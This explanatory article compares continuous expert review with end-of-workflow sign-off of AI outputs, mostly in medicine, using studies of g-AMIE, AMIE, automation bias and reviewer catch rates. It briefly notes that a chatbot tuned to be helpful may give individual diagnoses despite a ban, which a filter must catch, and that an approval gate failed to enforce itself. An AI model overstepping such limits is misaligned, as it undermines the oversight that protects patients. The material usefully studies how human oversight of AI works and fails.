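# Human review of high-stakes AI outputs: continuous expert review and end-of-workflow sign-off

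## Two ways to put an expert between an AI system and its users

In human review of AI outputs, a qualified person checks what an AI system produces and corrects any errors. Organisations use it when a mistake would do serious damage and nobody can show that the system makes few enough of them. For example, a radiologist reads a report that a program drafted from a scan, a loan officer checks a refusal before the letter goes out, and a pharmacist checks a dose. Most arrangements use a version of one of two designs, or a mixture of both.

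Sign-off requires an expert to approve an output before it reaches the user. The system does all its work first, and the expert then approves, corrects or rejects the result.

In continuous review, experts check the system throughout the work and after release. At checkpoints within a task, a reviewer can inspect and correct an intermediate decision, such as which drug a question is about, before the system calculates a dose. Experts also audit released outputs, and they rate outputs so that developers can see where the system needs correcting.

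A use of AI is high-stakes when a wrong answer can injure people or deprive them of money or rights, even if the system errs only once in ten thousand answers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds customers of the company's Claude models, uses a similar definition. The high-risk uses it lists affect health, legal rights, finances, livelihoods, or access to housing, education and essential services, and they expressly include recommending a medication dose. Anthropic requires sign-off for such recommendations. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it, and that person remains responsible for its accuracy. When a model controls physical equipment, Anthropic instead requires that a qualified person be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time.

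### A medication service as an example

A hypothetical service answers 1,000 questions about medication a day, and 20 of the answers contain a harmful error. Some give a wrong dose. Others leave out a warning about a second drug the patient takes. An error where something is missing from the output is called an omission. A pharmacist needs two minutes to review an answer and catches 60% of the errors in the answers they review. These figures are all invented.

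Coverage is the share of outputs or decisions that an expert looks at. The catch rate is the share of errors in the reviewed material that the reviewer notices and corrects. An escaped error is one that reaches the user despite review. If the service requires sign-off on everything, coverage is 100%, the pharmacist corrects 12 of the 20 errors, and 8 escape. The review takes 2,000 minutes, or just over 33 hours, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. Reading a random half of the answers would halve the hours and, on average, the number of errors caught.

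The example assumes a fixed catch rate, but real catch rates depend on the task and the reviewer. It also ignores the correct answers that a tired or overcautious pharmacist might change for the worse.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

People who promise this kind of review usually say there will be a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses are used to train the model. A pharmacist could do any one of these without the other two, so a patient learns very little from the phrase alone.

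An expert group of the European Commission defined three terms for human oversight in 2019, and *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats its wording. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group said is often "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means people oversee the system's activity as a whole and decide when and how to use it, if at all.

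Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, assign human-in-the-loop to high and medium risk and human-on-the-loop to low risk. In their clinical-trial examples, human-in-command and human-in-the-loop both describe sign-off, or something close to it. A researcher reviews a system's predictions of safety risks and approves, changes or rejects them under human-in-command, and reviews a system's choice of trial participants and confirms it or not under human-in-the-loop. Only the human-on-the-loop example looks different, because the system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes on the ones it cannot handle.

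Practitioners nonetheless think in these terms. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described human-in-the-loop as the present default, and many expected to move to human-on-the-loop later. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. This was not possible in a defence case, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however good the technology becomes.

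Building a review process requires decisions that the labels "continuous expert review" and "end-of-workflow sign-off" don't specify. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, lists several open questions, including when a human should step in, which cases should have priority, who should review them and what should happen to the feedback. Five questions cover most of these decisions.

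Expert review can happen at different times. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, distinguishes review during design, review in real time and audits after the decision. It considers real-time review the most consequential because a person can still intervene before the output takes effect. An audit comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong dose, though it may protect the next one. AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps, so experts can also review their work partway through a task. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) separates checkpoints that the designers fix in advance from reviews that the coordinating software requests during the run, for instance when behaviour looks unusual or costs rise. It also warns that reviewers perform worse when requests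 come too often or under time pressure.

A service must separately decide how many outputs the expert sees. It can use routing, which sends some outputs to an expert and releases others according to estimated risk. It can also use a random audit, in which experts review randomly chosen outputs regardless of the system's confidence in them. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, recommends routing outputs that score below a threshold and also periodically checking a representative sample of all outputs to find failures that the automatic scores do not yet detect.

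The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer can see. A pharmacist who sees only the finished answer can judge whether the dose is normal for an adult. To judge whether it is right for this patient, the pharmacist also needs to know the patient's age, kidney function and other medicines. Checking whether the system misread its source requires the source itself. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI systems make errors that checking the output alone will not reliably find. They add that agents produce intermediate material faster than people can read it, so giving the reviewer everything would not solve the problem.

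The reviewer also needs power to change the outcome. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm. A reviewer can also lack this power for purely technical reasons. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), an approval gate is effective only if a rejection changes what the system can do next. The book's author tested an approval queue and found that the software stopped enforcing the gate when a required program file was missing. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, the right to halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault without fear of reprisal.

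Last, the expert's judgement has to feed back into the system. If the pharmacist corrects a dose in only one answer, the system may make the same mistake tomorrow. In a rating loop, experts score outputs, the scores lead to changes in the system, and experts score the changed system again. The EDPS recommends practices that would provide information for such a loop: recording and analysing every override, and regularly auditing a set share of the decision logs, for example 10%.

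### Combining the designs

These choices are largely independent, so an operator can use different designs for different answers. The medication service could require sign-off for every answer about children, release routine answers at once, audit a random sample of released answers each week, and send the findings of both groups of pharmacists to the developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of this kind, with closer human involvement where the value at stake is high or the people affected are vulnerable. It also notes that a person cannot approve each action when an agent plans and acts over a long task, so reviewers need a record of what the agent did.

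The fullest attempt at a common framework for such arrangements is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 research seminar. It defines human oversight as one or more people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it, in order to reduce risks sufficiently. It judges the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe. By that standard, signing every answer does not in itself make oversight effective.

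Their framework separates a task from its oversight, which it divides into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. In the systemic layer, a designer watches many cases for signs that the model's performance is drifting, and eventually retrains it. In the compliance layer, a hospital officer orders that retraining on the basis of patients' reports. People in each layer follow the same cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and can pass problems they cannot solve to another layer. Continuous review extends beyond the real-time layer, where sign-off takes place, into the other two.

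Gaube and colleagues also set out the conditions for oversight to work. To monitor, the overseer must have access to signs of trouble, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible with the time and resources available. The pharmacist's review can fail at any of these points. The patient's kidney function may not be on the screen, the pharmacist may not read it, or the pharmacist may see the problem but have no button for rejecting the answer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer's intentions must fit the role, which rules out a reviewer whose real aim is to clear the queue.

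Effectiveness also comes in degrees. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Next is error detection, where the person looks for faults in outputs that seem finished. Sign-off mostly relies on this. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects the bad outputs, leaves the good ones alone, and the pair does better than either would alone. The framework is a design tool and contains no counts of errors caught. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

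### Older forms of the problem

Manufacturers faced a similar choice long before AI. Under final inspection, which resembles sign-off, an inspector examines finished goods and rejects the defective ones. Under in-process control, which resembles continuous review, workers measure the process while it runs and adjust it when the measurements drift, so that fewer defective parts get made. Walter Shewhart developed a standard tool for this, the control chart, at Western Electric in 1924. It plots samples against the limits of normal variation. The comparison is imperfect because the pharmacist often lacks the gauge and agreed tolerance that a factory inspector usually has.

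*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines how automation affects the people who inspect its work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied process plants and flight decks, observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at monitoring. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People also become worse at taking over, since skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the monitors of her day were relying on abilities they had acquired as manual operators.

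She thought another irony was more serious. The plant owner installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. When the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Not all of this applies to sign-off. The pharmacist has a new answer to review every two minutes, rather than a still dial to watch, and can look up a dose in a reference work. But with 20 harmful errors in 1,000 answers, the pharmacist meets one on average every 100 minutes, and learns from the correct answers in between to expect the system to be right. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes a case about police work that is close to Bainbridge's. The argument is that a person can sensibly oversee a tool that produces one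 score for a defined task, because the person supplies the wider context, whereas a general-purpose system does the analysis itself, so real oversight takes the time and expertise the system was supposed to save. This is true when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, but not as a general rule, because checking an answer can take much less time than writing one.

Even a reviewer with enough time may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. A pharmacist with this bias could review all 1,000 answers and catch almost no errors. The EDPS cites an experiment in which radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It also describes a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made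 the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS concludes that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

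## How sign-off at the end of a workflow works

Suppose a patient asks the medication service whether he can drink alcohol while taking metronidazole, an antibiotic. The software identifies the drug, looks up its interactions and drafts an answer. Under sign-off, it holds the draft and prepares a package for the pharmacist. The package usually contains the question, the draft and some of the material the software used to write it.

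The pharmacist takes the package from a queue, reads the draft and checks it against the sources. They may edit it to correct a dose, add a warning or make a sentence clearer. If they approve the answer, the software sends it. If they reject it, the software tries again or the patient gets no answer. The pharmacist can also take over and deal with the patient directly. A careful service keeps both the draft and the approved version so that people can later see what the review changed.

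By the time a pharmacist reviews the draft, the software has made all its decisions. If it misread metronidazole as metformin, a diabetes drug, it looked up the wrong drug and may have written that a glass of wine with dinner is usually fine. That is reasonable advice for most people on metformin, but pharmacists usually tell people on metronidazole to avoid alcohol. A pharmacist who can see the patient's own words has a good chance of spotting the mix-up. It is much harder to spot if the pharmacist gets only the draft and a reference page about metformin, because the two agree.

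### The argument for sign-off

The argument for sign-off has three premises: an expert sees every output, the expert sees it before it can do harm, and one named person decides. Medicine used this arrangement long before AI. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that some clinics require a physician to co-sign prescriptions, tests or referrals that nurse practitioners and junior doctors propose.

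The strongest premise of sign-off is that review should happen before release, because a later audit comes too late to help the same patient. But holding answers for review delays them, and a patient who describes a swollen throat after a first dose should not wait behind forty routine questions. A service that relies on sign-off therefore needs a faster path for emergencies.

Requiring sign-off does not guarantee that an expert reads every output, because software can hold an answer until someone presses a button but cannot make that person read it. Logging how long each package stays open would help a little, since an approval after four seconds suggests that the reviewer did not read it properly. The log would not detect a pharmacist who looks at the screen for two minutes while thinking about something else.

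Naming one person as responsible for sign-off gives that person a reason to be careful and gives the patient someone to hold to account. In some fields the law requires it. But it doesn't give the reviewer more time or information. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each answer signs 240 in an eight-hour shift and is responsible for all of them, including those whose packages left out a fact the pharmacist needed to judge the answer.

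The argument for sign-off also depends on the finished package showing the reviewer what they need to judge it, an assumption its supporters seldom state. The system that may have made the mistake also writes the package. When it gets something wrong about a patient, the same error affects both its summary and its advice. Supplying the original conversation helps, though reading all of it takes much of the time the summary was meant to save. Even the full conversation contains only what the system asked about. If it never asked about kidney disease, the pharmacist has to notice that the question is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong number.

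### How g-AMIE prepares a case for approval

Google has built and tested a sign-off system designed to address this problem. It is based on AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), the company's research chatbot for medical consultations. In July 2025, Vedadi and colleagues introduced a restricted version called g-AMIE, with the "g" standing for guardrails. It interviews the patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A primary care physician then reviews the case and decides what advice the patient receives.

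The work is split this way because only licensed professionals may legally give a patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan. Vedadi and colleagues define individual advice as any diagnosis of the particular patient, and any recommendation of treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes that fits that patient's situation. The chatbot takes the patient's history alone, before any such advice is given. The physician can review a batch of cases after the interviews, so the number of patients the chatbot can interview at once does not depend on how many physicians are free.

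The interview has three phases. The chatbot first asks about the complaint, symptoms, medicines and medical history until it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses. It then asks narrower questions to tell those diagnoses apart. Finally, it summarises the patient's answers, asks the patient to correct the summary, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.

Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a chatbot tuned to be helpful may give one even when instructed not to. g-AMIE therefore uses a second program to check every reply before the patient sees it. If the program finds individual medical advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts to avoid keeping the patient waiting. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and declined to discuss specific possibilities.

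A physician signs off on the diagnosis and the plan but not on these replies, so the filter is the patient's only protection during the interview. The filter has to keep individual advice out of the replies, but people don't always agree on what counts. Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations for individual advice reached 80% agreement.

After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts. The subjective part records what the patient reports, and the objective part records measurements and test results. The assessment gives the likely diagnoses with reasons, and the plan lists tests, treatment and follow-up. g-AMIE writes the parts in that order so it summarises the facts before drawing conclusions. It then drafts a message to the patient.

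Ten physicians helped design the review screen, and all of them wanted the SOAP format and access to the conversation. The screen shows the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript, and must then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Putting the transcript beside the note directly addresses the metformin problem, and it seems to have worked for errors of that kind. In one case, g-AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find this kind of omission by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in human clinicians' notes.

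The transcript was less useful when a reviewer wanted the answer to a question nobody had asked. For each case, examiners had listed ten "red flag" symptoms worth asking about, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. That was more than either group of clinicians covered, and a good doctor would not ask about all ten. But reviewing physicians could not message the patient for a missing answer, so their only option was a full follow-up consultation. In interviews afterwards, reviewers asked for ways to call the patient, order a test or send someone straight to emergency care.

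### What the reviewers accepted

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases, each with a known diagnosis and a list of appropriate next steps. For each case, the same actor played the patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note.

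Twenty more experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or a program had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians rated the conversations, the notes before and after editing, and the reviewers' decisions. An automatic grader compared the diagnoses with the known answers.

| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
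|---|---|---|---|
| Interview free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Reviewer accepted the draft message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

The comparison with clinicians is weak evidence of how well they perform in normal practice. They had to type instead of talk, and they couldn't share a diagnosis, although physicians in particular learn to connect their questions to one. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* acknowledges that the workflow suited the AI system and that the clinicians had no training in it.

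Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. A physician could therefore review five cases in the time three consultations take. This gain is real but modest for a system that does the whole interview and writes the note. Reviewers declined to send the message in four of the 60 cases, and if each of those patients then needed a full consultation, the saving would shrink to about a third. The 40% figure also compares two separate studies, because nobody in this one carried out ordinary consultations.

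Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were much longer. Those interviewed found the editing mentally demanding. They were often writing for the patient, the next doctor and whoever handles the billing at the same time.

### Why an edit is not proof of useful review

Frequent approval and editing of drafts does not necessarily mean that sign-off is working. In the g-AMIE study, reviewers accepted 93.3% of drafts, many of them after editing. Independent physicians found that the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases, reduced it in 13 (21.7%), and made no difference in the other 43.

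Many of the edits had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Reviewers shortened g-AMIE's long notes and often deleted its reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another. A log of edits would record such a deletion in the same way as the correction of a dangerous dose. Similarly, a log of a lawyer's edits to a contract would record the restyling of a clause in the same way as the removal of an unenforceable one. The absence of an edit is just as hard to interpret, because it could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it. To tell these cases apart, someone has to compare the draft and the approved version with an answer known to be right, which an operator rarely has.

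A diagnosis that starts out good has more room to get worse than to get better, so some decline after editing could be regression towards the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall back on a second measurement. The clinicians' weaker diagnoses tended to improve. Edits to g-AMIE's plans generally made the choice of tests worse but the follow-up arrangements better. Reviewers often added advice on when to seek more urgent care, which may protect a patient without changing the diagnosis.

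Physicians also disagree with one another. The independent raters thought that the reviewer had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE cases, but the raters and reviewers may have had different clinics in mind, since the study never specified one. A reviewer picturing an emergency department and a rater picturing a family practice could reasonably want different messages. Vedadi and colleagues expect that trained reviewers with more options would do better, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

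Sixty cases are also too few to measure whether sign-off stops rare, serious errors, which is its main purpose. At the medication service's hypothetical rate of 20 harmful errors in 1,000 answers, a sample of 60 would contain about one. A reviewer who made small, pointless changes to dozens of notes but stopped one fatal prescription would be worth having, even if a measure of average quality showed no benefit. Experiments that plant serious errors can test whether reviewers stop them.

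Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that adding an expert always makes the result safer. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), Epocrates' synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, says that physicians sometimes misjudge when to trust a model, so their supervision may lower its accuracy. As drafts improve, reviewers' changes will more often replace right answers with wrong ones, unless reviewers get better at leaving good drafts alone.

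### Trials with real patients

Some companies already divide the work in a similar way with real patients. At K Health, an online clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses and treatments. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a licensed clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and the company issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review.

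Google has since tried AMIE itself in a working clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients in Boston who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. At the end of the chat, AMIE showed patients possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician, without waiting for approval. Instead, a physician watched every conversation live over a video call, could stop it if there was a risk of harm, and corrected any errors with the patient straight afterwards.

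The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions when a supervisor added or corrected something, for example when AMIE placed a past operation in the future. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. Both numbers are small, but the trial had no comparison group, and it excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help with their mental health.

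Staff sent each treating clinician the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they had not had a chance to read either one. This was partly because AMIE ran separately from the clinic's records, so staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. It was not a failure of sign-off, since nobody had to approve anything. Software that blocks release of the transcript until someone approves it would have forced someone to open the file, but it would also have made patients wait or led busy clinicians to approve a transcript they had no time to read.

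Clinicians who did read the material found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases. In interviews, they said they spent less of the visit gathering information and more of it verifying what AMIE had gathered. Unlike g-AMIE's reviewers, they could ask the patient, in person or on a call, whatever the chatbot had missed. But some supervising physicians warned that clinicians might fixate on the diagnoses AMIE had suggested and stop looking for others.

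A larger trial should provide the comparison with standard practice that the Boston study lacked. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the trial, which will test AI-supported online care with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. The announcement does not specify whether a physician must approve the system's advice before patients see it.

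## How many errors reviewers catch at sign-off

To measure a catch rate, researchers have to know how many errors the reviewer could have caught. Some plant errors in drafts and count how many survive the review, which gives an exact count but in an artificial setting. Others study ordinary work by checking real drafts and their approved versions against a reliable record of the facts, and counting the errors in each. Those counts leave out any errors the researchers missed.

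The measured rates below range from about 16% to about 91%, all from medicine. They may not apply to law or software, because a programmer can run code and a lawyer can look up a cited case, while a physician reading a draft often has no equally quick test.

### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a score that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists scored about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect, but a large drop remained. The radiologists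 could see the whole image, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the result.

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation closer to the sign-off of written answers. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. They edited the replies as they saw fit and then "sent" them.

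Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts, out of 18, that contained a serious error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

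Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least four others must have edited it and left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

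The sample is small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share of such physicians who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The study also covers only four errors, and a different four might have been easier or harder to see. It supports the claim that competent physicians often send serious mistakes in a setting like this one, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

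A study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026 found a lower detection rate. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters with medical information written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, some of which the model had made up. They detected 15.8% of these hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Ashoo warns against applying the figure to experienced physicians, which is fair given how much experience mattered in the mammogram experiment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

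More troubling, the clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher. Defenders of sign-off often assume that experts will check answers more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. Either these clinicians didn't, or the extra care didn't help them catch more errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of a model's output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and they could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

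Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. The flawed set still included three sound recommendations, so the errors probably lowered scores on the three faulty cases by more than these averages suggest. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

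This trial measured lost accuracy rather than errors caught, because the physicians were making their own diagnoses and had no draft to approve. It compared good advice with bad advice and had no group working unaided. The trial shows that bad advice could still reduce physicians' accuracy considerably after 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, since every participant had taken the course, so it doesn't support Ashoo's interpretation that training made no difference.

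A separate trial with 111 medical students did include a group without AI explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations made students' diagnoses significantly less accurate than those of the unaided group, while correct explanations brought no significant gain. Qualified reviewers know more than students and may be better able to resist a plausible but wrong explanation. Still, the result is some evidence that a wrong suggestion can make a reviewer less accurate than they would be without AI.

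### Errors in real drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the results of a trial, published in October 2026, in which researchers counted the mistakes a language model made by itself in a paediatric emergency department. They randomised 153 children to discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or to drafts by the model, which ran on the hospital's own computers. They could analyse 117 cases, of which 58 had AI drafts.

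Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing them. The model had added 22 statements that the child's record did not support, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It had also spelled out 22 abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors corrected only six (27%). The percentages are imprecise because the counts are small, but the gap between them is wide.

Of these 44 errors, 20 remained in the final records, although the doctors had changed 83% of the drafts. The raters judged none of the mistakes in the final records to be serious, so a count of escaped errors should not be read as a count of injuries. But finding no serious errors in 58 documents means the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

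In 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, clinicians fully or partly adopted an AI system's harmful advice in 59% of the cases where it appeared (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*). The system's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but it gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Of these recommendations, 46.2% concerned unsuitable medicines and 31.6% left out a critical diagnosis that the clinician should have considered.

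For about 78 of every 1,000 patients, the consultation included harmful advice, and for about 46 of those 78 the clinician followed at least some of it. That implies a catch rate of about 41%. The true rate could be lower, because a clinician may ignore a recommendation without noticing anything wrong with it, or higher, because some clinicians who "partly adopted" the advice may have left out the dangerous part. Follow-up found no patient whose health suffered as a result. The Kenyan clinicians had more information than a pharmacist approving answers from a queue, because they used the system during the visit and could question and examine the patient.

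### The case of the dictated notes

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018).

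Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two American healthcare organisations. A student listened to each recording repeatedly, at different speeds, and wrote a reference transcript under the supervision of two physicians. The researchers compared this transcript with the software's draft, the version a professional transcriptionist had corrected, and the version the physician signed. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including through billing or a lawsuit.

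The notes went through two reviews, first by transcriptionists and then by physicians at sign-off. The transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41, a fall of 91%, and the physicians reduced it further to 21, a fall of 49%. The share of notes with at least one such error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% after the first review and to 7.8% after the second.

These are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce mistakes, as one transcriptionist did by typing "hom" for "him". The physicians also had a harder job, because the transcriptionists had already removed most of the obvious errors. Even so, the contrast is relevant to how a review should be organised. Transcriptionists normally work with the recording, so they can compare every phrase of the draft with what the physician said. Correcting the draft is also their whole job. The physician gets a clean-looking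 page back, often a day later, between patients. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours. The quickest signature came within a minute of the note's return and the slowest after 146 days. Few people would remember what they had dictated after that long.

The physicians' results also varied by document type. When minor errors are counted, sign-off removed 59% of the remaining errors from office visit notes, but only 19% from operation reports and 16% from discharge summaries. These physicians were checking their own words and could compare the text with what they remembered meaning to say, which someone signing off on an AI's answer cannot do.

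*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes results for 105,934 women in a Swedish breast screening trial. Radiologists working with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and raised no more false alarms. The trial did not count how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, but it supports human review by showing that a person and an AI system can do better together than two people. Experiments like that of Dratsch and colleagues still show radiologists following wrong suggestions, so how well the pair performs depends largely on how often the AI is wrong.

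### Which errors get through

| Study | Reviewers and material | Errors they could have caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *npj Digital Medicine* study, from Ashoo | Junior clinicians, simulated encounters | Hallucinations by GPT-4o | 15.8% |
| Biro and colleagues, from PcMED Project | 20 primary care physicians, 18 simulated replies | 4 errors per physician | About a third |
| Kenyan clinics, from Sivanathan and colleagues | Clinicians in 16 clinics, real patients | Harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters | 41% at most |
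| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Emergency doctors, 58 real drafts | 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations | 27% |
| Paediatric trial, from Yesil | Emergency doctors, 58 real drafts | 22 unsupported additions | 82% |
| Zhou and colleagues, sign-off | Physicians, 217 notes they had dictated | 41 clinically significant errors | 49% |
| Zhou and colleagues, earlier review | Transcriptionists, the same 217 notes | 468 clinically significant errors | 91% |

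The type of error accounts for some of this spread. Reviewers tend to miss a wrong detail that fits its context. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either reads naturally in a medical history. A doctor who only checks whether the sentence makes sense will miss a wrong expansion. To catch it, the doctor has to go back to the original shorthand and work out what its author meant. An invented symptom is easier to spot for a doctor who has just seen the child, because it doesn't match what the doctor remembers.

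Speech recognition produces similar substitutions. In the notes that Zhou and colleagues studied, the software turned Rapamune, which prevents organ transplant rejection, into verapamil, a heart medicine, and kept the dose of 4 mg a day. It also changed a patient's age from 17 to 70. O'Kane and colleagues mention a dictated instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day, which one program transcribed as at least ten minutes. The resulting sentences are all grammatical, and a reader who doesn't know the case could accept any of them.

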